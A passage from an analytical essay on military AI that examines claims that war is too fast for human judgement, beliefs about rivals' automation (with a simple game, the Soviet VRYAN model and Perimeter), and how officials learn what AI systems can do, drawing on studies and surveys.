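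Ukraine added autonomy to its drones mainly because jamming was cutting the link between pilot and drone, not because its pilots reacted too slowly. Bondar reports that autonomous guidance for the final approach raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures are rough, but the gain is large enough to explain the demand for autonomy even if reaction speed didn't matter. Both armies also adopted drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed by radio. These drones keep a human in control, so they would not have solved the problem if it had mainly been slow human reactions.

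Fast targeting hasn't made the war in Ukraine move quickly. Both sides have sensors, not just one as Westmoreland had imagined, so each can see and strike troops who gather for an attack. Both therefore disperse and move cautiously, and from late 2022 the front moved slowly for long periods.

### Which part of the process is faster

People who say that war has become too fast may mean that software finds targets and assigns weapons more quickly, that the whole decision cycle is quicker, or that human judgement now delays the cycle. An official can have good evidence that targeting is faster without having any for the other two claims.

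The evidence for faster targeting is good. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images, so software that picks out the few worth examining must save time. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. If the two gains multiplied, targeting would be 50 times as fast, but the official did not say how the figures were calculated, and the agency helped build the system.

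The most widely repeated figure compares the performance of about 20 people using Maven with that of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people. It comes from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. To learn how the Pentagon had managed to build the system, her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise in June 2023. Her comparison doesn't include targets per hour, time per target or errors, so it is unclear what "performance" meant.

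The two cells also worked in different conditions. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell faced an enemy who was hiding. The 20 people also had help that isn't included in the headcount. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell is widely seen as the most efficient in US history, but the failed strikes on Iraqi leaders were the kind of urgent attack that such a cell handles, so matching its efficiency would not be enough to show that the new cell chose the right targets.

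Later writers have described the result as if it measured speed. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for the statement that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting "by a factor of 100". But Probasco compared numbers of staff, and 2,000 is 100 times 20. The saving in staff is impressive if it holds up in war, but 20 people could do the work of 2,000 without finishing it any sooner.

Accuracy is a separate problem. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven had correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for analysts from the same corps. The software has changed since, and identifying an object is only one step towards a correct strike. But in the first example of the threshold model, the machine had to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to justify letting it decide, even if people were never in time. An accuracy of 60 per cent would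 have been too low, however urgent the decision. Soldiers in the exercises seem to have understood this, since Probasco found that they switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy falling.

There is much less evidence that the whole decision cycle has sped up, though some steps outside targeting are clearly faster. AP reports that Air Force special operations troops in the Iran war used software to produce a lower-classification version of top-secret intelligence within seconds, so that drone operators could see it. But the cycle also includes deciding what the operation is for, getting permission, and finding out whether the last strike worked, which Igloo White's analysts failed to do. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's project to connect the whole process across the services. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office found in April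 2025 that the project still had no guiding framework and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. Without such goals, the Pentagon would struggle to show how much faster the cycle had become.

Whether people are the bottleneck depends on how they spend their time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled in an interview that before these tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Those figures are his recollection, not a measurement. If a decision took 100 minutes at that ratio, removing the analysis entirely would save 3 minutes, while collecting the data ten times faster would cut the total to 12.7 minutes without shortening the analysis.

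After that improvement, though, thinking takes up 24 per cent of the time instead of 3. If collection became a hundred times faster, the total would fall to about 4 minutes and thinking would take up three-quarters of it. People can become the bottleneck without slowing down, because software has sped up the other steps. An officer who sees work waiting for analysts may conclude that war is moving too fast for human judgement, even though the same analysts are producing decisions 25 times as fast as before.

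Leaders can also create time pressure through the goals they set. Army leaders told Probasco that they hoped units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people divided these equally and each worked alone, each decision would get 72 seconds. That limit would come from the leaders' goal, not from the enemy, and they could give each decision more time by considering fewer targets or adding staff. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a product that could add to the pressure, because commanders who receive options faster have more of them to judge.

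Leaders could use the time AI saves in different ways, even with much the same software. AP reports that officials at US Special Operations Command told a 2026 conference they wanted AI to take over routine work and leave troops more time for their mission, while a Pentagon official stressed finding and striking targets more quickly.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay dispute the idea that machines are taking over from slow humans. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that today's AI is a cheap way to make predictions, that is, to fill in missing information from data. Deciding what to do also requires judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it usually become more valuable, as cheap cars make roads more valuable. Goldfarb and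 Lindsay therefore expect cheaper prediction to increase the value of good data and human judgement.

In the threshold model, a machine can estimate the probability that a vehicle is hostile, but a person has to put a number on how bad it would be to hit a harmless one. A mistake in that number does far more damage when the machine makes a thousand predictions an hour. The US Marine Corps has long taught something similar. Its manual *Warfighting*, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, says that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" and depends on experience and creativity.

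Goldfarb and Lindsay think automation works where the data are good and people agree on what they want, as in much of logistics. Where the aim is clear but the data are poor, they warn of premature automation, and Igloo White looks like an early case. They recommend that people and machines work together when the data are good but the judgement is difficult, and that people decide when the data are poor as well. They also expect enemies to attack the data, as the North Vietnamese did with their buckets.

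Defenders of machine speed can reply that human judgement, however valuable, is no use if it comes too late. Missile defence is their best example. A ship's radar mounted 20 metres up cannot detect a missile flying 5 metres above the sea until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. From that distance, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second reaches the ship in roughly 90 seconds, and one travelling at 700 metres per second takes roughly 40. If eight of the faster missiles came together, a crew that considered them one at a time would have less than five seconds for each, because it must fire before they arrive.

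This is a good argument for letting the machine fire, but the defence still depends on human judgement. Officers have hours or weeks to decide in advance when to switch on the automatic mode, which speeds and headings count as threatening, and which areas are off limits. Goldfarb and Lindsay could accept this arrangement, since the aim of saving the ship is clear and a fast object skimming the waves towards it is almost always a missile. But rules written in advance can only deal with situations that somebody foresaw. An airliner or a friendly jet near the battle may fit a rule written for something else.

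Drone swarms extend the argument about speed to land warfare, because they could overwhelm defenders with sheer numbers. But the word "swarm" can mislead, because a large attack is not always a fast one. Russia launched 810 drones at Ukraine in one night in September 2025, but long-range drones of the common Shahed type fly at about 180 kilometres an hour and need more than half an hour to cover 100 kilometres. Defenders had time to track them and send out gun crews and piloted interceptors. Their problem was a shortage of people and weapons, which either automation or more crews can ease. By contrast, fifty small drones that appear two kilometres from a vehicle and fly at 100 kilometres an hour arrive in 72 seconds, which is too little time for any crew to assess them all.

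The attacker in these examples has enough time for human judgement. Before launching the swarm, the attacker can choose the targets and timing, and loses little by having a person approve them. An attacker who wants the drones to hunt for targets after they lose contact has a reason to automate, but as with Ukraine's pilots, that reason is the lost connection rather than a lack of time.

### Where the belief holds

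The belief is well founded for the last minute or so of defending a ship, vehicle or base against missiles or many small drones at once. A person does not have time to judge each object, delay is dangerous, and there may be almost no civilians in the sky or sea nearby. The case for automation is weaker when airliners share the sky, because the machine's accuracy then matters more.

The belief is partly true of targets that appear briefly, such as a mobile missile launcher that drives out, fires and hides again. Faster software can leave a person more of the few minutes available to decide, and this may be enough. If it isn't, whether to let the machine fire on its own depends on what the launcher could do if it escaped and what else might be mistaken for one.

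Militaries collect more images, video and sensor data than people can review, so automating the sorting makes sense even in a slow war. But that volume is a poor reason for automating the decision to strike.

The belief is wrong for planned attacks on buildings and other fixed targets, which include most of the targets that staffs can prepare before a campaign starts. A high rate of strikes on such targets, like that on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, does not show that a force has to attack that fast. Choosing whom to attack in a city is also badly suited to machine speed, because mistakes do so much harm and the data are often poor. Saddam Hussein's escape in April 2003 illustrates that even an urgent target may not be at the location a computer gives.

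Nuclear retaliation is the hardest case because few decisions need more judgement and leaders would have little time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. But a state whose weapons can survive the first attack does not have to respond before it lands. Basing missiles on submarines and hardening command posts can give leaders time to decide that a faster computer could not.

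General statements about "the speed of future warfare", such as the one in the revised US targeting doctrine, leave out these differences. An officer who accepts such a statement still has to ask how many seconds the task allows, who set that limit, and what would happen if the decision came late.

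## Beliefs about what rival states are automating

A government that doubts its own machines may still let them make decisions if it expects a rival to do the same. The single-decision model does not include this reason. A game with two governments and invented payoffs shows how much a government's belief about its rival can affect its choice.

### A game with two governments

Suppose two governments must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to automate a military judgement. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both automate, each gets 1, because neither gains an advantage and both run the risk of accidents. A government that automates alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. For either government, the payoffs are:

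| | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Automate | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability the government assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, and automating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is at least as good as automating if p is 50 per cent or more. A government that puts p at 60 per cent should therefore hold back, and one that puts it at 40 per cent should automate, even if both agree about what the machine can do.

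If tests show that the government's machine is worse than expected, lowering both payoffs from automating by 0.5, the threshold for holding back falls to 25 per cent. A government that put p at 40 per cent would now hold back, but one that put it at 10 per cent would still automate. A government that was certain its rival would automate would also automate, unless the results eliminated the whole payoff of 1.

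This assumes that only the government's own machine is flawed. If the rival's machine has the same flaws, falling behind does less harm, so poor results in the government's own tests should also reduce its fear of the rival. Officials are likely to miss this if they know the faults of their own prototypes but assume that the rival's prototypes work.

The outcome changes if automating alone is worth 4, because automating is then worth 3p + 1, which is always more than 3p. A government will therefore automate even if it is certain the rival will hold back, so belief in a decisive first-mover advantage is enough to end restraint. Vladimir Putin expressed such a belief in 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

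With the original payoffs, a government loses one point if it misjudges its rival in either direction. It gets 2 instead of 3 if it wrongly expects a restrained rival to automate, and 0 instead of 1 if it wrongly trusts a rival that automates. But the harm from unfounded suspicion can grow, because a rival that notices the automation may copy it. Each side then gets 1, and the first government will think its suspicion was correct from the start.

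### What American and Chinese officials believe

Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who later signed the Project Maven memo, worried publicly about military automation by rivals. In a December 2015 speech he quoted Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, as saying that a fully robotic unit able to fight independently might soon be possible. A few months later Work said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete. But Gerasimov had been describing a hope, and when Russia tried out the Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, in Syria in 2018, its operators repeatedly lost contact with it.

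Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned in November 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. Such advertising is poor evidence of which decisions the Chinese army leaves to drones. In the United States, Anduril's marketing of the Altius shows the same gap between what a company advertises and what the military automates.

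Elsa Kania's 2017 study of Chinese officers' writing found that Work's plan to keep the American lead through AI and autonomy had influenced their thinking. A speech meant to justify staying ahead of China could therefore give Chinese officers a reason to catch up.

Chinese experts were less confident about their own forces. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found experts worried about poor data, networks and testing. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, has collected the Chinese military's criticisms of its own commanders. One stock criticism, the "five incapables", is that some officers cannot judge a situation or make a decision, among other failings. Leaders who believe this have a reason to automate, but officers who can't judge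 a situation would also struggle to supervise a machine.

Officials on each side know about their own failed tests but see the rival mainly through speeches, parades and sales brochures. This encourages them to overrate the rival. The problem is worse for autonomy than for missiles, because satellites can photograph missile silos but, as Horowitz points out, nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is.

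When evidence is missing, analysts may fall back on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as they do. An American who expects war to reach machine speed may assume that Chinese generals are planning for it. Work's remark risks the opposite error, assuming that the rival has fewer scruples. The stated policies are similar on nuclear weapons, at least. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz says that the United States, Britain, France and China have all rejected letting AI decide on nuclear use, but he calls Russia "the wild card".

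### Does a rival's automation increase support?

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz surveyed Americans and found that they were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. He varied this information at random, so it probably caused the difference.

A 2018 Brookings Institution poll found a similar pattern. Thirty per cent of respondents said the United States should develop AI for warfare, and 39 per cent said it should not. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already doing so, 45 per cent said it should and 25 per cent said it should not. This is weaker evidence, because the same people answered both questions and may have guessed the purpose of the second.

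Neither survey shows why people changed their minds. They may have feared falling behind or decided that a weapon other countries want must work. Supporting development is also a smaller step than letting a weapon choose its targets.

Leaders may not respond as the public does. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public moved in the same direction over 98 per cent of the time, but it also notes that other studies found fairly large gaps between the two on nuclear issues.

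### VRYAN, a computer model of American intentions

In the 1970s the KGB built a computer model, VRYAN, to warn Soviet leaders of an American nuclear attack. The name was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model in a top-secret study in 1990. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it gained decisive superiority, so they tried to measure how close it was to having that superiority.

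About 200 KGB employees entered the data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force and natural resources. The database's 40,000 weighted items reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. The program set American power at 100 and rated Soviet power against it. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at a rating of 60, though they preferred 70. If the rating fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45.

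The rating looked precise, but it was alarming only if a stronger United States would attack, and economic data could not test that assumption. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the KGB fed the model selected data that tended to confirm the agency's existing fears. PFIAB suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, who was less impressed and warned that Soviet computer projects didn't always get built.

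Some of the Soviet fear was reasonable. Most Soviet missile submarines were in port, and the bombers would have needed hours or days to get ready. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. But Soviet planners also feared, wrongly, that the new Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. According to PFIAB, Warsaw Pact sources thought the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. The Soviets were more seriously wrong about American intentions, since the United States was not planning to attack.

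In 1981 the KGB began an intelligence operation called RYAN to look for signs of an attack. A study by the CIA (1997) judged that the Soviet alarm was closer to genuine, though some Western observers had dismissed it as propaganda. The Soviet navy also prepared for a shorter warning. Before 1980 its duty submarines had to be able to launch within four hours, and by some time between 1982 and 1985 they could launch within 20 minutes.

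It is less clear that VRYAN caused any of this. The Politburo received monthly reports from the model, but PFIAB could not establish how much the reports influenced the Politburo and found no sign that the model was tied to war plans. Soviet leaders were already accusing Washington of abandoning détente, partly because of its new missiles and its reaction to the invasion of Afghanistan. VRYAN may mainly have expressed their existing fear as a number, which would still have mattered if it made the fear harder to question.

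American analysts were also mistaken when they concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. PFIAB blamed mirror-imaging, saying the analysts knew the United States would not start a war and assumed the Kremlin knew it too. Yet in November 1983, some Soviet forces had gone on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in which American aircraft taxied out carrying dummy nuclear warheads. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, chose not to raise the Western alert in response. PFIAB called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

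PFIAB wanted analysts to weigh separately how likely each explanation of a rival's behaviour was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it could do. An explanation with only a 20 per cent chance of being right would then deserve attention if ignoring it might start a war. The board called its own account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence, and historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

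### Machines that would retaliate

VRYAN only advised people, but the Soviet Union also automated part of the decision to retaliate. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who would still have to act. Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

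Perimeter may also have been meant to prevent a hasty launch. Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in Wired reported that it let Soviet leaders wait when a warning was uncertain, since they knew retaliation would follow even if they were killed. On this account, some automation allowed more time for human judgement. But the benefit depended on the sensors and the officer in the bunker, and a false signal during a crisis could have been disastrous.

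In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own AI-based system for automated retaliation. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving too little time to respond. But American missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so the need for such a fast response is doubtful. The threat to the president and to communications with the submarines is real, but officials could reduce it without automating the launch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted AI almost everywhere but said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

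A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to threaten rivals. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer can make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way, because fear of the consequences won't stop a computer from launching. The belief that a rival will automate is then a reason to back down, whereas in the game at the start of this section it is a reason to automate too.

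They tested this idea on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. The participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read an explicit nuclear threat. In one version Putin would decide whether to carry it out, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Each member of the public read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

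In the 2023 study, automation added 12.3 percentage points to the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line was 20 per cent with automation and 10.9 per cent without it. The 2024 public study left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

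The MPs put the chance of a nuclear attack at almost the same level with automation (39.1 per cent) as without it (38.5 per cent), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or that an unprecedented machine gave them a better excuse for backing down. On the full seven-point scale, the effect was only 0.18 points and was significant at the usual 5 per cent level only because the test was one-sided.

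The study also made the threat more believable than it would be in reality, because participants read that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a government could bluff about automation and that its rivals would struggle to check. If the claim alone is enough to frighten them, a leader may prefer to make it and keep control. The results therefore show a modest incentive to threaten automation, but not that leaders would accept the risk of automating.

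### Confidence in a second strike

Horowitz argues that the danger depends mainly on how confident a state is in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Leaders who are sure they can retaliate can wait, however fast the attack, but those who fear losing their weapons or their lives before they can retaliate may decide to launch on warning, give junior officers the authority to fire, or automate the response. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States.

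A rival's AI could weaken that confidence by helping the rival find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy. A launcher may move before a strike arrives, and tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors that are hard to power and to communicate with underwater. But a government that overestimates its rival's AI surveillance may automate anyway, which could be dangerous.

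The Soviet Union of the early 1980s fits the argument well. Its leaders feared a surprise attack, much of their force was vulnerable, and they developed Perimeter. Today's Russia is harder to explain because it has a large arsenal yet is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz suggests that Russia may rely more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. That explanation is plausible, but it adds another cause to the theory.

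In the interview with Texas National Security Review, Horowitz says that Chinese leaders have worried for decades that the United States could destroy their leadership in a first strike. His theory would therefore predict more Chinese interest in automation, but China has endorsed human control. It is also enlarging its arsenal, which Schwartz and Horowitz expect to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. A state that feels insecure can build more missiles instead of relying on automation. Horowitz accepts that there is too little evidence yet to test his argument properly.

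The type of government may matter too. Autocrats who distrust their soldiers could use AI to reduce the number of people who might disobey a launch order. But they also want to keep control, and an automatic launch would take the final decision away from them. Horowitz thinks the wish for control has been stronger so far.

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that states make their nuclear forces more secure, so they have less reason to automate. This could backfire if a rival misreads the improvements. In the late 1970s, according to PFIAB, Soviet analysts thought that new American missiles and bombers were meant for a first strike. Hard-to-find submarines are probably more reassuring than accurate missiles that can destroy silos, because submarines protect one side's weapons without threatening the other's as much.

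### Is it an arms race?

In 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter warning that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Paul Scharre disagreed in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used an older definition, under which an arms race requires two or more states to increase military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. He cited one estimate that American military spending on AI research was $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

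Spending has grown since then. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy in 2026, about 1.4 per cent of its budget request. This figure and the earlier one cover different things, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of growth. Spending may have risen further since the Iran war. China doesn't publish a comparable figure, so nobody can show that both sides are increasing their spending unusually fast.

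It is also hard to show that rivalry is the cause. The Maven memo named adversaries, but the Pentagon also had more drone video than its analysts could watch. Ukraine and Russia copy each other's drones, but each has a clear military reason for it. In the interview, Horowitz complains that the Pentagon has been slow to expand its use of AI tools that already work, which is not how a country in an all-out race would behave.

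"Arms race" is therefore a fair description of parts of the drone war in Ukraine, but the evidence that it describes military AI as a whole is weak. Competition can be dangerous without meeting the definition. Scharre himself worried that militaries might cut back on testing to field systems sooner. Calling the competition a race could make this more likely by persuading each government that its rivals won't hold back.

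### What could correct these beliefs

Confidence-building measures are steps rivals take to reduce the risk of a war neither wants. They include sharing information, admitting observers, agreeing on rules for military encounters and limiting the readiness of forces. In the two-state game, they help if automating alone is worth 2, because evidence of restraint can raise p above 50 per cent. If automating alone is worth 4, these measures are not enough, and governments must also make automation less rewarding.

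President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding ban on automated launch that more nuclear states would sign and write into their own laws. They also suggest that states threaten sanctions against any country that builds an automated launch system. These steps could reduce the advantage a state gains by automating when others do not, but only if someone discovers that it has done so.

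The main difficulty is finding out what a rival has automated, because no nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors read its launch software. Horowitz adds that states with the least secure forces may be the least willing to sign an agreement. Sharing methods for making AI safer may also help a rival by making its weapons more reliable. Horowitz would start with techniques that improve safety without improving performance, but concedes that it is unclear how this would work.

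His proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement is more practical. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to stop naval encounters from escalating through misunderstanding. A similar agreement could require states to tell each other when they deploy autonomous systems nearby and to explain accidents quickly. It wouldn't prove how much a drone decides for itself, and a government could still lie. But a government that had given notice of a patrol would find it easier to persuade its rival that a collision was an accident.

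Leaders can also correct a rival's belief by talking. A week after Able Archer, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. Soviet leaders could not verify this assurance, though they could see whether the next exercise looked less like preparation for an attack.

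## How officials learn what AI can do, and what they miss

Officials can't inspect a rival's software, and few inspect their own. A minister or general usually learns about AI from a company, a staff paper, an exercise, an intelligence report, a chatbot or the news. They may learn what a system can do without learning how often it fails.

### Demonstrations and company briefings

A demonstration shows that a system can work, but the company picks the task and the data, and has probably rehearsed. There are also too few trials to reveal an error rate. A system that is right only 90 per cent of the time would identify 20 targets out of 20 in about one demonstration in eight. In the first example of the threshold model, a system had to be more than 93.5 per cent accurate to replace a person. A general would have to watch 45 correct identifications in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the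 system was that accurate, and the targets would have to resemble those it would meet in war.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed the deadline and has not said how the projects are going. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. In May the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its staff or testing facilities to match. If they are right, officials will have to rely more on what the companies tell them.

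Officials could also learn from one another's purchases. In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and examined how prepared the agencies were to share what they had learned. An honest account of a failed purchase would probably teach a buyer more than another demonstration. No public study seems to have measured how much a demonstration changes a senior official's estimate of a system's accuracy.

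### Staff papers, wargames and intelligence estimates

A staff paper may reduce a long test report to a page. It will probably include the system's overall accuracy, but could easily omit the weather, the false alarms and the number of trials. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes officials using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, to write some of these papers. An official could therefore learn about the faults of AI from a summary written by AI. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that systems which filter information also shape the options that commanders think they have. This is plausible, but their essay offers no measurements.

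Wargames let officers see how delegating decisions to AI might affect a battle and their own staff, but the designers must decide beforehand how well the AI works. If the rules make targeting software right 95 per cent of the time, players learn what such software would do for them, but not whether the real product is that accurate. This matters because the Joint Staff credited wargames with helping to shape its April 2026 targeting doctrine. Some officers would also like language models to play the enemy, but then what players learn about a rival would partly reflect the model's habits.

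Intelligence estimates describe what rivals buy, publish and test. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 report to Congress in which the Pentagon judged that China's best models were catching up with American ones. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at about 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. These scores compare models on general tests, so an official can't learn from them which decisions Chinese commanders leave to software, or whether the software works on a ship. It is also unclear how much intelligence estimates influence leaders, as it was with the Soviet VRYAN model.

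### Chatbots at work

Officials can now try AI for themselves. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for a workforce of about 3 million. By July 2026, 1.5 million people had used it (MeriTalk, *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*). The latest figure, from September, is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These counts don't show how many users were senior officials or what they used it for.

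People who use a chatbot get a good idea of how well it writes and summarises. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised GenAI.mil for memos, presentations and award nominations, while some officials worried about false answers and bias. But the service handles only unclassified material, and MeriTalk quotes an industry adviser who says the department has mostly used its AI agents for paperwork. Generals who use it learn almost nothing about whether a vision model can find a tank under trees. They may trust Maven's image recognition too much because the chatbot wrote an excellent memo, or too little because it invented a regulation.

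Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, said at a July 2026 event that some Marines "just jump in and use it" and others are "very hesitant". He thinks training makes the difference. Training may explain how often people use the AI service, but frequent users can still be wrong about what it does well.

### News and science fiction

Journalists tend to report unusual events, such as a record number of strikes or a spectacular failure. An official who reads about either still doesn't know how often the AI system involved is right.

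Critics of the campaign against autonomous weapons have blamed films such as "The Terminator" for public fear of the weapons. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in a 2018 study, which they described on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of killer robots before they gave their views. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's attitudes.

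Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. Watching science fiction may turn people against the weapons, or people who already distrust machines may enjoy such films. The effect of the reminder is better evidence that the films influence opinion, but it appeared only in a small subgroup, where chance results are more likely. With about 500 people in each half, the study could also have missed a difference of a few percentage points in the whole sample.

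In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories also made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. But neither study examined what officials thought a machine could do. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter studied people with more influence, interviewing leaders of the campaign against killer robots and watching them at work. They are advocates, though, and generals may have learned different things from the same films.

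### What national security practitioners believe

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and 47 per cent of those had served in the Pentagon. The respondents included retired generals, former senior appointees, academics and people from industry.

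The researchers asked more than 70 questions about threats, opportunities, forecasts, war and policy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report these answers among others:

| Belief or preference | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Decision cycles too fast for human command are among the top three risks of military AI | 62% |
| Cyber defence is among the best military uses of AI | 73% |
| AI will make escalation between the United States and China more likely | 54% |
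| Only people should decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI should not control nuclear command systems by itself | 89% |
| AI should not kill without human authorisation | 56% |

Fear of machine speed is clearly common in this group. But the question about decision cycles covered military AI as a whole, so we can't tell whether respondents were thinking of missile defence, where the fear is well founded, or of planned strikes, where it mostly isn't. Support for banning lethal action without human authorisation was much weaker than support for human control of nuclear weapons.

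The survey measures opinion because almost none of its questions had an answer the researchers could check. Respondents reported how familiar they were with AI concepts but did not have to explain any, and none estimated the error rate of a system the researchers had tested. The main exception is the forecasts, which can be checked later. The median guess was that AI with human-level knowledge in all domains would arrive around 2032.

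The respondents don't represent officials in general either. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, so people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. Among respondents, 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The foreword suggests that the number of respondents kept the group from being "overly biased in either direction", but inviting more people in the same way would not remove this bias.

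The foreword also shows how easily a summary can mislead a busy reader. It reports that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority was 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is fewer than a third of the 111 respondents.

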